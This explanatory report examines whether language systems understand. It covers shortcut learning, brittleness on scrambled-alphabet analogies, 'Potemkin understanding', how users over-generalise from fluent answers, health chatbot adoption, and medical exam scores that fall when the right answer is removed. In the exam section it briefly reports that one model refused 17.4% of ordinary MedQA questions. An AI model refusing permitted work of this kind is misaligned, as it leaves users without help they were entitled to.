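# How language systems fail in healthcare, finance and driving when they are assumed to understand

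## What would it mean for a language system to understand?

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. Companies build products on these models that answer questions about symptoms, summarise financial reports and, in some cars, help plan the vehicle's path. The term *language system* covers any product whose answers or actions come from a language model, including one that also takes in images or controls a vehicle.

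Many users assume that a language system understands what it is doing because its answers are fluent and often correct. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and about what the question means. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) surveyed both sides in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* and argued that the question matters in practice because the answer bears on how far people can trust machines to drive cars and diagnose diseases.

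### From predicting text to seeing and acting

Developers first cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for a single prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over the whole body of text. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the result is an approximation of how language continues in a given context, not a table of stored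 replies.

Developers then train the same weights further. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback turns people's preferences between responses into a reward signal. Many recent models, called reasoning models, also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model does not keep learning from its conversations.

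A company then wraps the model in a product, with standing instructions, filters, search tools and databases. The product can run some of the model's output as commands and feed the results back to the model as new text, which changes what the system can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models), while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

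Developers usually make a vision-language model by adding an image encoder to a language model. The encoder is a second network that turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers of the kind the language model already uses for tokens. Developers then train the combined model on pictures paired with text. A vision-language-action model also outputs actions. It is trained on camera images paired with recorded behaviour, such as the path a human driver took, so that its output resembles that behaviour. This training does not guarantee that an answer about a picture depends on the picture, because the wording of the question often predicts the answer well enough.

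### The dispute

Mitchell and Krakauer report that, until recently, AI researchers broadly agreed that software for recognising faces or translating text did not understand its data the way people do. Large language models ended that agreement. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so agreeing did not imply that any existing product understands language.

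Sceptics hold that a model trained to predict words learns the form of language but not its meaning. It can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt one. Sceptics add that people are poor judges of whether a machine understands because of the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a machine with understanding at even a slight humanlike cue. The effect is named after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled some of its users.

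Mitchell and Krakauer's best evidence concerns BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a benchmark in which it had to pick which of two statements fitted an argument. Other researchers then noticed that certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the items to remove this pattern, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. A cue that predicts the right answer in the test data without being the reason the answer is right is called a *shortcut*. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that much larger models can pick up statistical patterns too subtle for any human test-writer to spot. The argument from shortcuts applies just as strongly to a model trained on video from cars, since pictures contain misleading regularities too, although the argument from training on words alone is weaker for such a model.

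The case that language models understand used to rest on benchmark scores, but models can score well by using shortcuts. Better evidence now comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this evidence to argue that models can have three kinds of understanding. *Conceptual* understanding links different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When they raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge, which showed that the pattern helped produce the model's output. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects such concepts into facts and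 keeps track of changes. *Principled* understanding replaces many memorised cases with a compact rule. Small models sometimes make this switch abruptly, late in training, and begin to solve problems they haven't seen before.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model only counts which words follow which, but they do not show that any particular answer can be trusted. Beckmann and Queloz accept that shallow tricks and deeper mechanisms coexist in the same model, so one has to ask which of them produced a given answer.

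Others distinguish kinds of understanding rather than asking whether a system understands or not. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may have created new modes of understanding, suited to different problems than human understanding is. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from embodied, experiential understanding. In Lin's view, current models have a good deal of functional understanding in limited areas and no experiential understanding.

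### Asking a more exact question

Much of this quarrel arises because people use "understand" to mean different things. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose replacing the question "do machines understand?" with "does S understand T?", where S is a specified system and T is a specified target. S might be language models in general, one trained model, that model with a search engine attached, or the model together with its human user. T might be English grammar or a patient's feelings.

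Whether a language system understands depends on what counts as understanding. A *model-based* account defines understanding as having the right internal structure, while an *ability-based* account defines it as performing well across the right range of cases. Some people add a requirement about history, for instance that the system's competence come from real contact with the thing understood, or a requirement about conscious experience.

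Chen and colleagues show why the choice between accounts of understanding matters with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores past measurements in a table and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION applies Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score must prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who looks at how the programs work prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also prefer EQUATION if the tester asks about a time missing from the table, for which LOOK-UP has no answer.

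The remaining steps in their procedure are to check that the evidence fits both the chosen account of understanding and the breadth of the claim, and only then to make the claim. A hospital following these steps might narrow "Does the chatbot understand medicine?" to a question it can test, such as whether this version of the product, with these tools, can tell an emergency from a minor complaint when patients describe symptoms in their own words.

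### A definition by behaviour

A definition based on behaviour is the most useful for someone deciding whether to rely on a system. In the rest of this report, a system "understands" a task to the extent that it does the right thing, for the right reason, in a new situation. Most of this definition comes from Melanie Mitchell. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* reports that she told a scientific meeting in 2024 that the core of understanding is being reliable and "doing the right thing in a new situation". The definition leaves consciousness aside, and a system may meet it for one task but not another.

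Here, a system is right "for the right reason" if its output depends on the features of the case that make the answer correct. Nobody can observe a reason directly, but a tester can check for this dependence with a *perturbation test*, which changes the input in a way that should leave the right answer unchanged, or change it predictably, and then compares the output with what was expected.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy alone can overstate or understate how well a model grasps abstract ideas. The study used 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. With the grids written out as numbers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 77% right at its medium effort setting, against 73% for people. The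 researchers also asked for the rule, and the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle, but Claude Sonnet 4 listed the rarest colour codes in numerical order and took the second smallest, which happened to give the correct output. When the same models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply (o3 got 6% right at the same setting without programming tools), yet a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones. Sorting rules into intended and unintended takes human judgement, and a written rule may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although rule and output agreed in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

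Newer models still show a version of the problem. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type, each with ten test grids, and tested models whose weights are public. The best model solved an average of 63% of individual grids but solved all ten in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. They also found that the models' internal representations formed orderly groups of puzzles according to the operation required, such as moving or recolouring an object. On a model-based account, those groupings are evidence of understanding, but on the behavioural definition they count for little until the models apply the rule consistently.

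The definition is hard to apply. Testers can try only a limited number of situations, and they often cannot tell which are new to a model, because developers seldom disclose their training data in full.

### Brittleness and the altered alphabet

*Brittleness* is a large drop in performance after a change that would not trouble a competent person. A simple example comes from the letter-string puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with its successor.

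In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored above the average for a group of university students on most puzzles of this sort, which they took as a sign of general analogical ability. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), suspected that GPT-3 was repeating familiar sequences, so they tried a made-up alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger version of the test with 28 reordered alphabets and several made of symbols.

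One of their alphabets is the ordinary one with b and u swapped, so it begins a u c d e, and near the end t is followed by b and then v.

Suppose the example is a u c d → a u c e and the puzzle is q r s t. Someone who has grasped the rule looks up what follows t in the alphabet provided and answers q r s b. Someone relying on habit answers q r s u. The rule is the same as before, and the only difference is that having seen the ordinary alphabet countless times no longer helps.

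On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets including the ordinary one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy dropped, most of all with symbols, even though a separate check found that the models could generally name the next letter in a made-up alphabet. People also did badly on harder puzzles, which added another change such as reversing the order, so those results are weaker evidence of brittleness. Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of numbers with one cell left blank. When they moved the blank from its usual bottom-right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%.

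These models date from 2022 and 2023 and answered without first writing out any reasoning. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation, that locating letters in a scrambled alphabet takes counting, which language models of the time did badly. Webb and colleagues tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it mostly used to find the letters' positions. On 120 puzzles, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 196 people. Without code, GPT-4 did clearly worse than people.

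That is a good reply on the question of analogy, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to use the system. A high score on the ordinary alphabet did not predict the drop on a scrambled one, whether the missing skill was analogy or counting.

The best recent models have closed the gap. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on 1,200 scrambled-alphabet puzzles each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, got 99% right when the puzzles used neighbouring letters and 97% when they used letters two places apart. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, got 59% and 30%, the second below the 51.5% that people scored in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues. All the puzzles used one scrambled alphabet that had been public for more than two years, so *contamination* (the presence of test items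 or their answers in a model's training data) may have helped the models. Even so, the claim that language models cannot do these puzzles is out of date, though success depends on the model and its settings.

### Why an exam tells more about a person

Schools and licensing boards test a tiny fraction of what a candidate should know and infer the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a well-chosen question exposes the error.

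They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. Call the correct interpretation *f*\*, and let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people can hold. A *keystone* set is a minimal set of questions such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has therefore understood the concept. The same inference holds for language models if the set of interpretations open to them, *F*ₗ, is the same as *F*ₕ. If models can misinterpret a concept in ways no person would, they can answer the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong.

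Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. A law graduate's score normally comes with legal experience and an ability to handle unfamiliar cases. Examiners rely on that connection, but nobody has shown that it holds for a model. The same caution applies to the medical exams that language models now pass.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the failure *Potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend. It occurs when a model answers the keystone questions correctly without correctly grasping the concept. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced lines that did not follow it, and then, when asked, correctly said that they did not rhyme as required. To measure how common this is, they used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts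 from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed on 40% of requests to produce an example and 40% of requests to edit one. When judging whether an example fits the concept, their failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than chance, which corresponds to about 28% wrong answers.

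A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected to that scaling and, more seriously, to the lack of a human comparison. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a definition may be a poor keystone even for people. The objection is fair, though Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated it. They ran a simulation in which models also had to classify several examples correctly before they counted as passing, and this improved performance on further questions only modestly. But without human scores on the same tasks, the study cannot show how far the models' gap exceeds an ordinary student's. The critic still thought the results were some evidence that language models generalise badly.

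A second experiment depends less on the choice of keystone. The researchers asked each model for an example or counterexample of a concept, and later asked it to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

Later work still finds related gaps, though they are smaller in the strongest models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), models were better at answering direct questions about other people's beliefs than at using those beliefs to answer something else. Extra help in the prompt and further training both recovered part of the difference, which suggests that the models had some of the missing ability but the original question didn't elicit it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both with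 reasoning switched off, were much better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing the acceptable answers. On one kind of problem the difference was 26 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Claude Opus 4.8, and on computer code it remained large for both.

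## How does belief in understanding lead to adoption?

Someone who gets one good answer from a language system has to guess what else it can do. As with exam scores, a guess that would be safe about a person can be wrong about a language system, and may lead people to use the system for work it does badly.

People can come to adopt a system after seeing it give a fluent answer, score highly on an exam or explain something convincingly. They infer that it will handle related tasks as a human expert would, and then buy it, rely on it or check its work less closely. Researchers have run experiments on how people form these impressions and generalise from them, but the evidence on why people adopt the systems comes mostly from surveys, in which respondents give many other reasons.

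### Guessing from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this guess. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. They did not name any particular model.

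For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. For example, learning that a model could answer a question about a television sitcom did not change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. When people did revise their estimates, they did so predictably. The researchers trained BERT, the early language model described above, to predict which pairs would lead to a revision. Given one pair that had and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, against 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggested that wrong answers affect people's estimates more than right ones. Over 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

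Judging a language model's ability from one correct answer can mislead people. Participants who saw a correct answer about the philosopher David Hume's theory of morality became more confident that the model could identify which of two short stories described a clearly wrong act. Meta's Llama 2 answered the Hume question correctly but got the question about the stories wrong, although one story involved a stabbing. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but then got a sum wrong.

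Errors of this kind can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *t* is 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 otherwise, and *h* is question *x*'s share of the work. A benchmark fixes *h* in advance, but in real use people choose it based on what they have seen the model do.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model scores at least as well on any fixed test. But a user who has seen it do multivariable calculus may give it all their mathematics, while a user of the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic. If the three kinds of question come up equally often, the second model answers two-thirds of the questions it is given correctly, and the first answers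 all of the questions it is given correctly.

To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared eight models with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. They scored each question as *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the person's belief that the answer will be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. Someone who uses this weight should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1, which might suit brainstorming, and 99% when α is 99, which is closer to what medicine needs.

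After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers found that GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight models at the 50% threshold, scoring 0.569, and worst at the 99% threshold, scoring 0.379. They concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The result is weaker than it sounds because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at 99%, in an estimate from 500 sampled pairs, and GPT-4 still came first at 90%. The users were simulated, and each had seen only one answer. The experiment is good evidence that people generalise from a model's answers in regular ways that can go wrong, but it does not show how often this leads to a bad decision with current models.

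An organisation can do more than a casual user to avoid wrongly assuming that a model understands. A bank can test an assistant on its own documents before giving it to staff, instead of judging it by how well it talks about finance in general. A carmaker that hopes a model will use common sense in rare road situations has a harder problem, because it has few examples to test. At some point it has to assume that a model that drives well in familiar traffic, or describes an odd scene sensibly, will also drive well in situations nobody has tested.

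### What a convincing explanation does

People also judge a system by how it explains its answers. In Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people in the United States each read a model's explanations for 40 answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either exam-style multiple choice or trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

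When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they had more confidence in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations left out.

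In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, compared with 34 for the short ones) made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence followed the accuracy of the answers more closely, but they did not get better at choosing answers themselves.

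Different people saw the same question with different styles of explanation, so the study gives good evidence that length itself raises confidence. The size of the overestimate is less certain because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, and someone used to a more reliable chatbot would expect them to do better.

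People also had some reason to rely on the models. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They didn't know enough to do better alone, and the explanations did not help them see when to look elsewhere. A patient reading about an unfamiliar illness is in much the same position. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health judged urgency more accurately than four smaller models. Yet in 69% of its explanations, a strict automated check flagged details the patient had not mentioned, some of which may have been reasonable inferences.

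Over weeks of use, people may also come to treat a system as more than a source of answers. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries for four weeks about how they used language models in seeking care, and then gave interviews. They used the models to understand medical terms, to communicate and negotiate decisions with their doctors, and for emotional support. The researchers describe the models as companions and report that this role changed the balance of trust and power between patients and clinicians, even though they had told every participant that the tools were no replacement for professional care. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether seeing the models as companions led patients to rely on them or the reverse.

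### What OpenAI offers and how many people use it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, and the chatbot draws on that information in its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) lists uses such as explaining test results, preparing for appointments and comparing insurance options. The company wrote that the product supports medical care, does not replace it, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

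This description is mostly about helping *users* understand their health, and it does not require the buyer to believe that the system understands medicine. Smithsonian magazine's headline, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users’ Medical Data*, attributes the understanding to the product instead. OpenAI's wording makes that shift easy, however. The January announcement refers to "ChatGPT's intelligence", and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a wider US release on 23 July, describes its best health model as stronger on tasks that need "careful judgment".

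OpenAI also looks beyond exam scores, evaluating its models with HealthBench, a benchmark in which doctors write the criteria for a good response to a realistic health question. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician at the company, as saying that a model must handle ambiguous and messy questions from real users as well as textbook ones. Many users still go beyond OpenAI's stated purpose for the product. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots of some kind to diagnose symptoms.

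News outlets have often misreported how many people use ChatGPT for health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT healthcare questions each day. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* applied the figure to Americans alone. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) applied it to US adults using ChatGPT Health, which had opened in January to only a small group of early users.

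Weekly figures are larger because many people ask about health only now and then. OpenAI put the number at more than 230 million people a week in January and more than 300 million in July. These too are users of ChatGPT as a whole. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) gives the July figure as 300 million questions a week rather than people, which would be far fewer than the billions of healthcare messages OpenAI counts.

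The scale of use has some independent support. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations, from July 2025 to June 2026, that US adults had agreed to share. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. OpenAI reports that health accounts for more than 5% of messages worldwide, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a conversation contains several messages and the Rutgers panel consists of volunteers.

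People can ask a chatbot about their health without trusting its answer, so whether they then see a doctor is a better sign of reliance. It is still a rough sign, because many health questions don't call for a visit. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health policy organisation, found that 42% of those who had asked AI about physical health and 58% of those who had asked about mental health did not follow up with a professional.

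### Do people adopt these systems because they think they understand?

In polls, the most common reason people give for using chatbots for health is speed. The table combines the KFF poll, the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, and a late 2025 survey by the US non-profit West Health. All figures are shares of people who use AI for health. Kikuchi and colleagues reported shares of all adults, 34% of whom were users, so their figures here are approximate conversions.

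| Reason | Kikuchi and colleagues | KFF (major reasons only) | West Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick information | 82% | 65% | 71% |
| Cost | 65% (chatbots are cheap or free) | 19% (could not afford a professional) | 27% (did not want to pay for a visit) |
| Lack of access | – | 18% (no regular doctor or appointment) | 16% (could not reach a provider) |
| Looking things up before seeing a doctor | 44% (deciding whether to go) | 41% (deciding whether to go) | 59% |
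| Privacy or embarrassment | 53% | 36% | – |
| Curiosity about what AI would say | – | – | 67% |

How much cost seems to matter depends heavily on what people are asked. Many like that chatbots are free, but far fewer say they use one because they cannot afford a doctor. Hardship matters more for some groups. In the KFF poll, 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 cited the cost of care as a major reason, and 38% of users under 30 cited difficulty getting care.

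None of the reasons in the table is a belief that the chatbot understands medicine. Texas 2036, a policy organisation, may have misreported a figure that seems to come close. It said that 65% of AI users in the KFF poll turned to AI partly because they thought its information was as reliable as a health professional's. In its own announcement, KFF gives 65% as the share who wanted quick information and doesn't mention reliability. Earlier research by the Pew Research Center, which Kikuchi and colleagues cite, found that people who got health information from chatbots were more likely to call it convenient than accurate.

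Still, a quick answer attracts only people who expect it to be good enough. Among the users whom Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. People who have had helpful answers before have reason to return, even without a theory of how the system works. Their experience can mislead them if they cannot tell which answers were wrong, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but that mistake differs from believing that the system understands.

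Adults who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to use chatbots for health (60%, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned). Enthusiasm may lead people to try a chatbot, or good experiences with one may make them enthusiastic, and a single survey cannot distinguish between the two.

Fierce Healthcare reports that Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, attributed the demand to poor access to healthcare and to doctor's appointments that average less than 15 minutes. The company also says that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours (8am to 5pm). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 of every 24 hours fall outside clinic hours. But people sleep for much of that time, so the figure may still reflect a need for help when clinics are closed.

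Need and belief may also be connected. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care. People with nobody else to ask may grow to trust what they have, or they may have fewer chances to hear a doctor correct it. In either case, it would be wrong to count each user as moved only by need or only by belief.

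The evidence only partly supports the claim that belief in understanding drives adoption. Experiments show that the style of an answer can raise confidence, and that people expect a system with one human ability to have the others that usually accompany it in people. No survey cited here shows that these beliefs, rather than speed or cost, lead people to use health chatbots. A better test would randomly assign people to groups and offer them the same product, described to one group as a system that understands medicine and to another as a program that predicts text, then compare how much each group used it and how often they checked its answers.

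Among professionals, AI use has grown most clearly in work that requires little belief that the system understands. OpenAI cites surveys by the American Medical Association in which the share of US physicians using AI for at least one purpose rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. The share using it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes rose from 13% to 21%, while the share using it to help with diagnosis barely moved, from 11% to 12%. These figures cover AI in general, and 72% of the physicians thought that AI could help with diagnosis. But a doctor can adopt a note-writing tool just because correcting a draft takes less time than writing one. The same reasoning could justify a bank's use of a system to summarise reports. It no longer holds if staff stop reading the drafts carefully, or if managers conclude from good summaries that the system can also be trusted to make decisions.

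## Do high medical exam scores survive changes to the questions?

Most medical benchmarks reuse questions that examiners wrote for people. The best known, MedQA, comes from the licensing exam that doctors take in the United States. Each of its 1,273 test questions describes a patient, asks for the diagnosis, the best next step or something similar, and offers four options. The score is the percentage of the model's choices that match the answer key, so random guessing would score about 25%.

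Scores on MedQA are now close to the maximum. In 2022, OpenAI's Codex got 60.2%, about the pass mark for human candidates. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models in September 2026 for *From Small to Large*. The best two, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, each got 94.7%, against 87% for human experts. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured 96.0% for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 96.6% of the questions it answered, but it refused 17.4% of the test, so its overall score was 79.7%. Scores are also high on Japan's national medical exam, where four models from 2025 got between 95.6% and 97.2%, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. Scores are lower on MedMCQA, a benchmark of Indian entrance-exam questions, where the best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's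 test got 83.8% and experts get 90%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can earn the same high score through medical knowledge, step-by-step reasoning, shortcuts or contamination. Contamination is possible because MedQA has been public for years. Altering a question can block one of these routes. If the score then falls, the model may have been relying on that route, provided the alteration did not also make the question harder.

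### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions and confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them.

One of the questions, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, concerns a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually corrects itself, so the right answer was "Reassurance". The altered version replaces "Reassurance" with "None of the other answers" and changes nothing else. Someone who knows that the foot needs no treatment should reject the other options and choose the new one.

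Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
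| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table, and The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* gives the same drops. The paper's text assigns three of the drops to the wrong models, and Dolan's article repeats the error for GPT-4o and Claude.

Bedi and colleagues argued that a model working out the answer should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. On that view, the models were matching details of the case to the option that usually goes with them.

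The altered questions are also harder for a reason that has little to do with shortcuts. Suppose a candidate thinks one option is 60% likely to be right and another 40%. On the original question, they choose the first and get the mark. When the altered question removes that option, they can only get the mark by rejecting the other answer, which they half believed. A person with incomplete knowledge would lose marks too, so the drop partly measures uncertainty that the original score did not reflect. Testing doctors on both versions would show how large this effect is, but Bedi and colleagues tested only models.

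Removing the best answer can also leave another acceptable one, especially when a question asks for the "most appropriate" step. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, so studies that replace answers without a clinician's review may overstate the drop in scores.

Models may also tend to avoid answering "none", whatever the question. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of more than 3,000 exam questions, one of which replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B each got about 64% on that version and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55%, while all three scored between 81% and 91% on every other version. When the researchers hid the question and showed only the options, the three models picked "none" in only 1% to 19% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, although random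 guessing would have picked it in 25%. The models had no patient to reason about in that test, so their avoidance of "none" looks like an answering habit.

Models also choose an answer when no option is valid outside medicine, but clear instructions may reduce this habit. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), models were given maths questions that had no valid option. They were warned that this could happen and that a wrong choice would cost a point. GPT-5-mini declined to choose 86% of the time, and the older GPT-4.1-mini 69%.

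Newer models still have trouble with missing answers in medicine:

- Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested GPT-5.2 on difficult published cases from the medical journal JAMA. When the right answer was missing, the model chose "None of the Above" about half the time, even though the prompt told it to do so after ruling out the other options. When the researchers worded the same option as "I don't know", it chose it only 25% of the time.
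- Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, which adds "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" to every question. It got 94.6% of the ordinary questions right and chose "None of the above" in 73.9% of the cases where that was correct. The prompt gave no warning that some questions had no answer, and the two sets contain different questions, so the gap is only a rough measure.
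- Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, found that GPT-6 Sol got 99.4% on 172 questions from Spanish specialty-training exams. Yet it never chose "None of the above" in 18 patient cases whose true diagnosis was missing from the list. The prompt asked for the "most likely" option, which may have encouraged it to pick the best of a bad set, and 18 cases is a small sample.

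The drop has shrunk in some tests since GPT-4o but has not disappeared. The tendency to avoid answering "none" matters outside exams because a doctor or patient may ask a system to choose among several possible illnesses when the real one is not on the list. Telling the system that the list may be incomplete is a simple precaution. On MetaMedQA, GPT-4o correctly chose "I don't know" 3.7% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 44% to 52% of the time with prompts that warned it about unanswerable questions.

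### An exam about an organ that does not exist

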